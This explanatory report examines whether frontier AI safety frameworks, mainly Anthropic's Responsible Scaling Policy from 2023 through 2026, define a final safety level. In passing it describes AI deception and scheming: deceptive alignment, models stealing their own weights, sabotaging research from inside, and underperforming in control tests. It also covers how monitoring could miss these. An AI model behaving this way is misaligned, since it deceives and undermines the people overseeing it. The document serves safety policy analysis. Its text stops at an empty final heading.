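# Whether frontier AI safety frameworks define a final safety level

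## What capability thresholds are, and what a final safety level would be

A frontier safety framework is a policy that an AI developer publishes about its most capable models. It lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a weapon, and the safeguards the developer will have in place once a model has those abilities. Each of these abilities is called a capability threshold. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, has a Frontier Safety Framework. Under all three, the safeguards get stronger as models become more dangerous.

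A developer might describe a final level on its scale of safety levels, at which it would have to show that its model is aligned, meaning that the model reliably has the aims and respects the limits its developers intend, even when nobody is watching. Past that point the developer would need no new safeguards, however capable its models became. Or the scale might simply stop at the last level the developer knew how to specify, which can look much the same from the outside.

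### If-then commitments

The central part of a framework is the if-then commitment, which says that if a model can do X, the developer will have safeguard Y in place and will hold back deployment or further development until it does. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives a detailed example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), about a model that can stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep experience in the field. The model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance (say, more than 10 percent) of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

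The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it. It may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Secure storage is needed because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model, or even keep it, until it can. In practice, that probably means pausing earlier, when tests first suggest that the threshold is close.

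It is hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. The most direct test would be to give novices the model and a laboratory and see whether they made a weapon, but nobody can run that experiment. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions on biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to be able to help a novice make a weapon, but doing well is much weaker evidence that it can. In 2025 several developers found that they could no longer rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A model can therefore be assigned a safety level without anyone having shown that it has the capability that defines that level.

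### Where the frameworks came from

This form of policy dates from September 2023, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, described it in the post *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Anthropic had released the first such policy a few days earlier with ARC Evals' help, and OpenAI released a beta version of its own in December, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. Part of the appeal was that people who feared catastrophe and people who thought that fear premature could agree on a policy that would halt development only if dangerous capabilities appeared before protections were ready.

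In the 2023 post, METR also considered longer-term cases. It thought a model able to copy itself, acquire resources and adapt to obstacles would require strong information security, which "assurance of alignment" could supplement or replace in the longer run. Society might one day manage such models by having many capable AI systems keep each other in check, but METR noted that this would also require high confidence in alignment. METR proposed no safeguards for a model that could cause human extinction, or that could automate AI research and so speed up the development of one that could. It suggested that a policy might commit to an indefinite pause until protective measures had improved enough, which might take major advances in basic science, but it did not say how anyone would judge when they had.

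Adoption rose quickly after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish a framework. Four more made the promise later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Of the other eight, six had published nothing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, while IBM and Samsung had made disclosures too limited to qualify, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework.

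The twelve documents differ more than their common label suggests. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers and found a median of about 18 percent. A company that adopted all of its peers' leading practices would score only 54 percent. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since published or updated fuller versions. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear lines of decision-making.

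### Two scales that end

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which are numbered sets of safeguards, loosely follow the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, also proposes that federal agencies set AI hazard levels modeled on biosafety levels and the categories for nuclear facilities. Biosafety levels stop at four, but the reason they can stop there does not obviously apply to AI.

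The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and National Institutes of Health describe the levels in a joint manual. BSL-1 is for microbes that do not ordinarily make healthy adults ill. BSL-4 is for dangerous and exotic agents, such as the Ebola and Marburg viruses, that often kill and for which vaccines or treatments are usually lacking. BSL-4 staff work at sealed cabinets or in pressurised suits with their own air supply, and the laboratory filters its exhaust air and decontaminates its waste. The scale ends there mostly because of the limits of the safeguards. Once a laboratory has closed every route it can between the agent and the people outside, it can add little more protection. A deadlier virus would go into the same room, since greater lethality does not make a virus better at escaping.

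The 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the US research institute RAND, uses a different sort of scale. Its five security levels describe how well a developer protects weights from theft, and each corresponds to a class of attacker. A developer at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, while one at SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states. Because the strongest existing attackers set the top of the scale, RAND could define SL5 even though it judged that no developer could yet reach it. The Carnegie Endowment primer notes that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind drew on these guidelines in their frameworks. If AI made the best attackers much better, developers would need stronger defences to meet SL5.

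A scale of AI capability has no apparent upper bound. Biologists can identify a worst known class of pathogen, and security planners can identify a best-resourced intelligence service, but nobody can identify the most capable possible model. A threshold picks out one ability, and later models can go well past it. Progress may also keep accelerating if AI systems take over the work of AI researchers. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) treat automated research separately from weapons and hacking because it has no single route to harm but could make many other risks worse. They therefore propose watching for a break in the rate of AI progress instead of estimating expected damage.

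Another difference, which seems more serious, is that the safeguards have to hold against the model they contain. A model that is very good at breaking into computers could threaten the security around its own weights, and METR acknowledged in 2023 that the model itself might steal them. Protections that were sufficient for one model may therefore be too weak for its successor at the same nominal level.

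Bounding the scale by harm instead would cap severity, if nothing is worse than everybody dying, but the probability of that outcome could still vary between models. Two models might both be capable of causing it, while one is far harder to keep from doing so.

### Highest, stopping and final levels

The highest defined level is the most demanding one a framework describes on a given date. It may be the highest because the developer thinks there is no higher level, or because the developer has not yet defined the next one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a table of developers' risk tiers, in which the entry for Anthropic's 2025 policy ends with a row for future levels, marked as not yet defined.

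A stopping level is one at which the developer commits to stopping. It may or may not be the top of the scale. Meta has said it will stop development if a model reaches its top threshold, Critical, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. At its top score, NVIDIA's framework instead requires a detailed risk assessment approved by an independent committee. OpenAI's first framework had separate stopping levels for deployment and development. The company could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. Anthropic's first policy did not tie its pause to a particular level. The company would stop scaling whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to comply with the safety procedures for the level concerned.

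Stops of this kind last only until the required safeguards are in place, after which the developer can resume scaling towards the next level. A developer can therefore set a strict stopping level without having a view on what the final level would be.

For a safety level to be final, the developer would have to declare it the last and state a condition that settles the safety question for all further capability. Engineers already use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. British regulators require one from the operators of offshore oil platforms, for example. Some AI frameworks call for a safety case, or for a looser analysis of the remaining risk, after the developer has put its safeguards in place. But an ordinary safety case covers one system in one setting, while the argument for a final level would also have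 to cover systems nobody has built.

Few safety arguments could hold at every capability level. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the arguments a developer might make about catastrophic risk into four kinds: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, the controls around it would prevent one, the model is trustworthy although it could cause one, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. The inability argument fails once models are capable enough. The control argument holds only while the safeguards are strong enough to contain the model, and the argument from AI advisers is only as reliable as the advisers themselves. Trustworthiness, which is a claim about alignment, is therefore the most plausible candidate for a condition that holds at every level. However, the evidence for it would come from existing models, and someone would have to show that it also applies to much more capable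 ones.

### Four questions to ask of a framework

1. What is the highest defined level? The answer can differ by type of risk, since a framework may set separate thresholds for biology, hacking and AI research. Levels that sound alike also need not match between companies. Anterola and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks turns on expected harm and OpenAI's on what the model can do, so that one model could reach OpenAI's High threshold without triggering Google DeepMind's.

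2. Are its safeguards specified? A developer may list controls, or it may state an outcome it has to show, for instance that a given class of attacker is unlikely to steal the weights. An outcome can stay fixed while methods improve, but it leaves more to the judgment of whoever decides that the developer has achieved it. Some developers leave the safeguards at the top for later.

3. Does any level require evidence of alignment, and of what kind? Among the capabilities that some frameworks cover, METR lists deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' objectives under monitoring and pursues conflicting ones in secret. Good behaviour in tests cannot by itself tell such a model from an aligned one. A bare requirement for "evidence" could therefore mean very little.

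4. Has the developer stated when it would need no further level? A promise to revise the framework does not count, and METR found provisions for updating in all twelve. An answer would name something that a developer could show about a model, and explain why showing it once would be enough for the models that come after.

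## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in September 2023. It described three AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and in it Anthropic promised to define the fourth before reaching the third. Over the next twenty months, Anthropic revised the policy three times and withdrew that promise. It had not yet written the ASL-4 safeguards when it first applied the ASL-3 safeguards to a model in May 2025.

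### Version 1.0

The first version (Anthropic, 2023) covered only catastrophes, meaning events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Each level had deployment measures, which addressed harm from customers or staff using the model, and containment measures, which addressed harm that could follow from merely possessing it, for instance if someone stole the weights or the model escaped during internal use.

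ASL-1 was for models that obviously posed no such risk, like a chess program or a language model from 2018, and required nothing. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities that were not yet useful to an attacker, perhaps because the models' advice on bioweapons was unreliable or no better than a search engine's. Anthropic classified Claude 2, its model at the time, as ASL-2. This required Anthropic to protect the model's weights from opportunistic thieves, train the model to refuse harmful requests, publish a description of its abilities and limits, and keep testing for signs of ASL-3.

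A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. To test for these signs, Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. In one, the model had to set up a working imitation of Anthropic's own service at a misspelled web address and collect customers' access keys. In another, it had to write a worm that would spread across a small network of poorly secured machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it met the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

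Refusal training could not keep a model out of ASL-3, because Anthropic counted any capability the model could gain from further training that cost up to 1 percent as much as the original training.

At ASL-3, Anthropic had to make theft of the model's weights unlikely for non-state attackers and significantly expensive even for states. It could deploy a model only if world-class experts failed to get seriously useful help from it after spending at least many dozens of hours on each dangerous subject. Anthropic would also use automated misuse detection and keep records of inputs and outputs for at least 30 days.

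Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts improvements in training methods as well as computing power, and every three months. It aimed to have the tests trigger while a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute below the threshold for real danger, so that the model would not cross that threshold between tests.

### The promise to define the next level

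Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 immediately and committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3, and so on." It called this approach iterative commitments. It did not try to define every level in advance because nobody had yet built a model above ASL-3, and it thought that anything it wrote about such models would almost certainly not last.

Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic specified that it would define the ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and the ASL-5 evaluations before it trained an ASL-4 model. If tests showed that a model in training was close to the next level, Anthropic would pause training until it had defined that level and put the containment measures in place.

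It was less clear how much Anthropic had to define. The policy's detailed provisions committed it to describing the ASL-4 capabilities and the tests for them. In the post announcing the policy, Anthropic (2023) went further and said it had committed to writing the ASL-4 *measures* before reaching ASL-3, which would also require defining the safeguards.

### What Anthropic expected of ASL-4

The policy included a tentative definition of ASL-4, which Anthropic expected to change a great deal. A model might reach the level by making AI the main source of national security risk in a major area such as cyberattacks, rather than just a contributor. It might also qualify if it could replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely in the real world, although people could still stop it with a focused effort. A third possibility was that its weights would give a massive boost to a malicious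 AI development program. Anthropic summarized an ASL-4 system as one better than the best humans in some key areas of concern, but not in every area.

Anthropic also guessed at the safeguards. Stealing the weights should be prohibitively costly for a state, even with help from the model itself and a significant number of Anthropic employees. Anthropic thought this would probably take new security research and multiple years of planning. Automated systems would check all use of the model for attempts to cause harm, steal weights or tamper with training, and alarms would start a shutdown. Outside auditors would verify the safeguards.

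Anthropic also expected to need an "affirmative case" that its models would not autonomously try to undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. This would depend on progress in alignment training, evaluation and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer). In the announcement, Anthropic said such assurance might involve, for example, using interpretability to demonstrate "mechanistically" that a model was unlikely to engage in certain catastrophic behaviours. It described such methods as unsolved research problems.

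This comes fairly close to a requirement to show alignment, because it concerns what the model would try to do as well as what others could stop it from doing. It is narrower than full alignment, since a model could satisfy it and still depart from its developers' intentions in many less serious ways.

Anthropic wrote that, unlike biosafety levels, its AI safety levels would probably continue beyond the fourth, ASL-4. It did not try to define the higher levels, but suggested that they might cover systems able to survive indefinitely against concerted human resistance, or to automate scientific research entirely. In the policy's table of levels, the row for ASL-5 and above contained only an ellipsis.

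### Version 2.0: levels become sets of safeguards

In 2023 Anthropic used "ASL" mainly for a set of safeguards, but also for models, so it could call Claude 2 an ASL-2 model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October as version 2.0, used the term only for safeguards. A separate list of capability thresholds determined which safeguards a model needed. Each ASL consisted of a security standard and a deployment standard, and a threshold could require one without the other.

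The list had two entries. The first was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and it required both ASL-3 standards. The second was the ability to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely, or to cause a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. It required at least the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic also expected to require stronger protection against states, especially for dramatic acceleration, and a "strong affirmative case" about the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals.

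Autonomous replication was no longer a threshold, because Anthropic had decided that the abilities it described in 2023 did not require ASL-3 safeguards. It made them a checkpoint instead. A model able to complete a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours would prompt Anthropic to test further and prepare faster. Anthropic also set no threshold for sophisticated cyberattacks, but promised to continue its assessment.

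Anthropic also loosened its testing rules. It replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue, from all the evidence, that a model was far enough from each threshold. It dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of evaluation could not yet support such a precise figure, and it lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer would make the final judgment, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic also consults on changes to the policy.

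A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. Anthropic would have to acknowledge this publicly and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic kept a narrower version of its promise about the next level. It said it would add the thresholds for requiring ASL-4 safeguards to the policy and assess any model needing ASL-3 safeguards against those thresholds before deploying it.

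### Version 2.1: four thresholds

Anthropic introduced the thresholds above ASL-3 in version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective 31 March 2025. It added a second weapons threshold and split the AI research and development (AI R&D) threshold in two.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use CBRN weapons | ASL-3 security and deployment standards |
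| CBRN-4 | Bring a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class state bioweapons team | ASL-4 security and deployment standards expected, with details to follow |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security standard, and an affirmative case about misaligned goals |
| AI R&D-5 | Cause a dramatic acceleration in AI progress | At least the ASL-4 security standard, possibly a higher one; an affirmative case expected |

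Anthropic quantified "dramatic acceleration" as two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate happening in one year. It estimated that the effective compute behind the leading models had grown about 35-fold a year over that period. Growth in training compute contributed a factor of 4.2, better algorithms 2.8, and improvements made after training about 3 (4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35). A model would therefore cross the AI R&D-5 threshold if effective compute grew roughly a thousandfold (35 × 35) in a single year, or if Anthropic projected that it would.

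The threshold numbers do not match the safeguard numbers. AI R&D-4 requires ASL-3 security, and AI R&D-5 requires at least ASL-4 security. The "5" refers only to a capability, and the policy has no ASL-5. Anthropic said that a model at AI R&D-5 might need more security than ASL-4, but it did not specify what that would be.

At AI R&D-4, the affirmative case had to identify the most immediate and relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. It would cover, "as relevant", the model's capabilities, evidence on its alignment, and mitigations such as monitoring. In 2023 Anthropic had imagined arguing that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures. Under the 2025 wording, it could accept that a model might try, if monitoring and other controls kept the risk acceptably low. The requirement for alignment evidence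 became firmer because it now applied at a definite threshold, but Anthropic no longer had to conclude that the model was aligned.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

In the changelog to version 2.1, Anthropic said it would no longer commit to defining the evaluations for level N+1 by the time it had developed models at level N. It said such a commitment would add unnecessary complexity because "Capability Thresholds do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels." Instead, it would reconsider the whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

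The explanation is somewhat persuasive. Once Anthropic had separated abilities from safeguards, a model could be well past a threshold in AI research but far from the next one in biology, so "the next level" no longer had a definite meaning. The four thresholds also required different combinations of security, deployment measures and written argument.

The point about discrete levels explains why Anthropic had to replace the old wording, but not why it dropped the 2023 promise to specify safeguards a full level ahead. It could have kept that promise separately for each type of risk, for example by specifying the CBRN-4 safeguards before it trained a model that reached CBRN-3. In version 2.1 it committed instead to describing the safeguards for a threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it. This allowed Anthropic to write the safeguards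 just before it needed them, although in 2023 it had thought that ASL-4 security would take multiple years of planning.

The change was easy to miss, though Anthropic did not hide it. Anthropic's web page listing past versions of the policy describes version 2.1 as a set of minor updates (Anthropic, 2026). The summary mentions the new commitment to review the thresholds but not the promise that this commitment replaced.

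### ASL-3 comes into force

On 22 May 2025, less than eight weeks after version 2.1 took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied the ASL-3 standards to a model for the first time. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the relevant threshold, CBRN-3, and described the step as precautionary and provisional. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said that in internal tests the model had been more effective than earlier models at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons. Because of those results, Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and its policy required it to treat a model as over a threshold unless it could show otherwise.

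The deployment safeguards were mainly meant to stop people from getting help with weapons. They included classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways around the protections and vetted users who needed exemptions. The security standard required more work, and Anthropic had estimated in the policy that it would occupy roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees.

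Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard between 2023 and 2025. The original policy required that even states could steal the model weights only at significant expense. By version 2.1, the standard no longer covered state programs that specifically targeted Anthropic. Version 2.2, which took effect eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, narrowed it again. The only insiders previously excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state, but version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

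Anthropic explained the second change in a changelog reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argued that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a widely shared method of bypassing the safeguards than from theft. The few employees able to steal the weights would not change the risk much. The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* suggests a less charitable explanation, that Anthropic could not meet the old standard. The timing gives this some support, but the post presents it only as a presumption, and Anthropic's argument about weapons is reasonable in itself.

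In the same changelog entry, Anthropic explained that the danger at AI R&D-4 comes from AI systems autonomously sabotaging the company's work from inside, and generally does not depend on stolen weights. Yet the only standard Anthropic had set for that threshold was the ASL-3 security standard, which protects weights from theft. Protection against sabotage therefore depended almost entirely on the affirmative case, which Anthropic had never written.

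Before the release, Anthropic also had to confirm that ASL-4 safeguards were unnecessary, and it concluded that they were. METR later saw the internal evidence behind Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 was below the autonomy threshold. By this point Anthropic had named the capabilities that would take a model beyond ASL-3, fulfilling part of its 2023 promise. It had not published the specific warning-sign tests it had also promised, having given up fixed tests in version 2.0. Nor had it written the ASL-4 measures mentioned in the 2023 announcement.

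### Sketches of an ASL-4 safety case

The affirmative case required at AI R&D-4 is a safety case about the model's own behaviour. Roger Grosse had explored what one might look like in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. The sketches are hypothetical and do not represent company policy. They address sabotage by a model with sophisticated strategic abilities, one through interpretability, one through control and one through incentives.

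The interpretability sketch comes closest to what Anthropic had suggested in 2023. Researchers would break the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that correspond roughly to concepts, and identify "features of high concern", such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan. They would then monitor these features while the model was in use. If the features became active more than a handful of times, the developer would withdraw the model and return to a weaker one.

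This assumes that researchers can find the right features. Goldowsky-Dill, in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, asked how they would do so. A feature for harmful intent should almost never be active in ordinary use, but automated labelling methods currently need examples of a feature being active. The features that matter most to the argument may therefore be among the hardest to identify. If researchers missed one, they could mistake the lack of detected activity for evidence that the model is safe.

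The control sketch relies on monitoring and restrictions to contain a model that may be misaligned. Developers can test these measures by having a model try to get past them. The test is informative only if the model tries as hard as it can, which a scheming model might not do.

The incentives argument is that a model is less likely to have acquired a tendency to sabotage, or aims that sabotage would serve, if training never rewarded them. To rely on this, researchers need to know what their training rewarded and how what the model learned carries over to new situations. Both are hard to establish from outside.

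Control does not show that a model is aligned, since it is meant to work even when alignment has failed. Interpretability and incentives bear on alignment more directly, but they address whether one model is likely to commit sabotage, which is a much narrower question. Grosse also conceded that none of the three sketches fully addresses the risk of sabotage.

In 2025, Anthropic tried out a complete safety argument before its policy required one, writing a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. In presenting the report, Anthropic acknowledged that it had published sketches but never a full affirmative case. Samuel Bowman, a researcher at the company, discussed the work in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025). The 60-page report took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people, and covered nine representative pathways to catastrophe.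 Bowman's team had planned to use the usual division into arguments from capability, alignment and control, but found it inadequate for current models. He said that without monitoring, existing models could already do "a lot of quite scary things", so the team could not rely on the models being too weak to cause harm.

The formal requirement did not apply to any model that Anthropic assessed while version 2.2 was its latest policy. In February 2026, two weeks before a rewritten policy took effect, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

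### The four questions

1. **What was the highest defined level?** In 2023 it was ASL-3. From March 2025 the highest capability thresholds were CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5, but ASL-3 was still the highest set of safeguards that Anthropic had written out. It never defined ASL-5.

2. **Were its safeguards specified?** At ASL-3 they were, in 2023 largely as a list of measures and from 2024 mostly as outcomes to demonstrate. For ASL-4, versions 2.1 and 2.2 gave only the aim of the security standard, which was to prevent states from stealing the weights. They contained nothing on what the deployment standard would involve.

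3. **Did any level require evidence of alignment?** AI R&D-4 did, as one part of an affirmative case, and Anthropic expected the same at AI R&D-5. It set no test that the evidence had to pass, and monitoring could make up for weak evidence. The weapons thresholds did not require any.

4. **Did Anthropic state when it would need no further level?** No. In 2023 it expected levels beyond ASL-4 and hoped that the scheme could extend to extremely powerful AI. In 2025 it stopped promising a next level, but only because it had stopped thinking of capabilities as coming in levels. It still planned to review the list of thresholds at every upgrade, and it gave no condition under which those reviews would end.

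## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and stopped numbering the safety levels that its models had not yet reached. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has four capability thresholds and describes, for each one, the safety argument a developer should be able to make for its models. Anthropic did not promise to make all of those arguments itself. It revised the policy four more times, reaching version 3.4 in July, and that version was still current in mid-November. By then Anthropic had concluded that it had met the most demanding of the four thresholds.

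### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic's main argument was that the overall risk from AI depends on all the leading developers. If one company paused to build better safeguards, it might only let companies with worse ones set the pace of development, and it might lose its own ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

In the post announcing the rewrite, Anthropic also described what had gone wrong with the old policy. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models entered a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, they passed most of the tests that Anthropic could run quickly, which left the level of risk unclear. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models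 are available by the time such studies finish. Government action on AI safety had also been slow, and policymakers had become more interested in competitiveness.

Anthropic also thought that a single company might be unable to meet the higher levels, and it cited RAND's judgment that SL5 was not yet achievable. It wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. So by 2026, not knowing what the upper levels should contain was no longer the only reason Anthropic had left them blank. It also knew enough about them to doubt that it could comply alone.

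In an appendix to the new policy, Anthropic gave a different reason for dropping the numbers. It had found specific lists of controls for future levels "overly rigid", and it now preferred to describe what sort of argument a developer should make. It kept the term "ASL" only for safeguards already in place. Rigidity is a fair objection to lists, but Anthropic could have bound itself to make the arguments instead, so only the point about competition explains why the commitments became weaker.

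### Recommendations for the industry and plans for Anthropic

For each threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the company's own plans and, separately, a recommendation for the whole industry.

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do | What any developer should be able to argue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons: the model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use them | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights |
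| Novel chemical or biological weapons: the model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop them | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on specific threats | The same for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
| Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings: the model could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | AI systems will not commit such sabotage |
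| Automated R&D: the model fully automates or dramatically accelerates the work of large, top-tier research teams | Carry out a programme of security research, logging, alignment assessment and testing, and report on it | Neither users, thieves, insiders nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

A model can cross the misalignment threshold without becoming more capable, because the threshold also depends on how heavily people rely on the model and how much access it has. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could manipulate its successors' training or the evidence about their safety.

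Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for novel weapons. The old threshold was significant help with weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic now asks whether a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. It also lowered the scale of harm to one comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

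A policy that describes safety arguments instead of controls leaves more to judgment, and Anthropic acknowledged that developers could disagree widely about what counts as a good argument. It would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate, probably under national regulation. Until that happens, developers mostly judge their own arguments.

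The rewrite also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic sets for itself and describes as ambitious but achievable. They are not hard commitments, although Anthropic says it will try to avoid weakening a goal simply because it cannot meet it. By April it had launched its "moonshot" security research projects, which explore unusual ways to protect model weights from the best-resourced attackers. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic judged in October that it had completed another goal, nearly three months early. The goal was to find ways around its weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic compared its automated system with the results of reward programmes it had run between April and September.

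The other new document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated R&D. Anthropic has to discuss whether it has crossed a threshold, whether it meets the matching recommendation, and why the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If Anthropic finds the industry-wide risk high and relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to it, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Anthropic can therefore proceed without meeting its own recommendations if it discloses this and explains why.

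Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model past the automated R&D threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot properly assess its conclusions. The Trust has also been able to request a review since version 3.2, in April.

### The automated R&D threshold

Of the four thresholds, automated R&D calls for the strongest measures. In principle it covers any field in which very fast progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons. For now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research, partly because it is easier to assess and partly because faster AI progress could quickly bring on all the other dangers.

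Anthropic can reach the threshold in two ways. The first is for its models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is for AI progress to accelerate dramatically, for reasons probably related to automating the research. The second requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at double the earlier rate, that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that continuing the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

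As in the 2025 policy, doubling the rate means two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's new example, a developer normally uses 3 times as much computing power each year and makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient. The gains multiply:

- At the normal rate, one year brings 3 × 3 = 9 times as much effective computing power.
- At double the rate, one year brings 9 × 9 = 81 times as much.

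An 18-fold gain in one year would be twice the usual 9-fold gain, but well short of two years of progress, which would be 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would also not be enough by itself. If AI made algorithms improve at twice the rate, 9-fold a year, while computing power still grew 3-fold, the total gain would be 27-fold, or one and a half years of progress in one.

In version 3.0, Anthropic kept its 2025 test, with progress from 2018 to 2024 as the baseline. Readers pointed out that the wording could refer to either AI progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that it meant AI progress. It also introduced the two routes and the 81-fold example, and replaced the fixed historical baseline with the rate Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions".

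Under version 3.1, Anthropic could have counted AI as doubling the rate of progress even if progress had not sped up. If gains from other sources fell to half their earlier rate and AI made up the difference, progress would continue at the same pace but be twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Version 3.4 excludes this case by adding a second baseline, the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It also requires that further acceleration be likely, whereas version 3.1 required only that it be possible.

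In the changelog, Anthropic said it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which better AI produces still better AI at a growing pace, and that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". This is difficult because Anthropic has to measure overall capability and estimate how fast it would have grown without AI assistance, which nobody can observe. It then has to work out how much of the difference is due to AI and how much to other causes.

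The change in version 3.4 makes sense if the aim is to detect a feedback loop, but less so for some of the safeguards attached to the threshold. If AI systems do much of a company's research, they may be able to tamper with it whether or not progress is speeding up. The full-replacement route covers the extreme case, but a company could depend heavily on AI for a long time before reaching it.

### What the threshold asks about alignment

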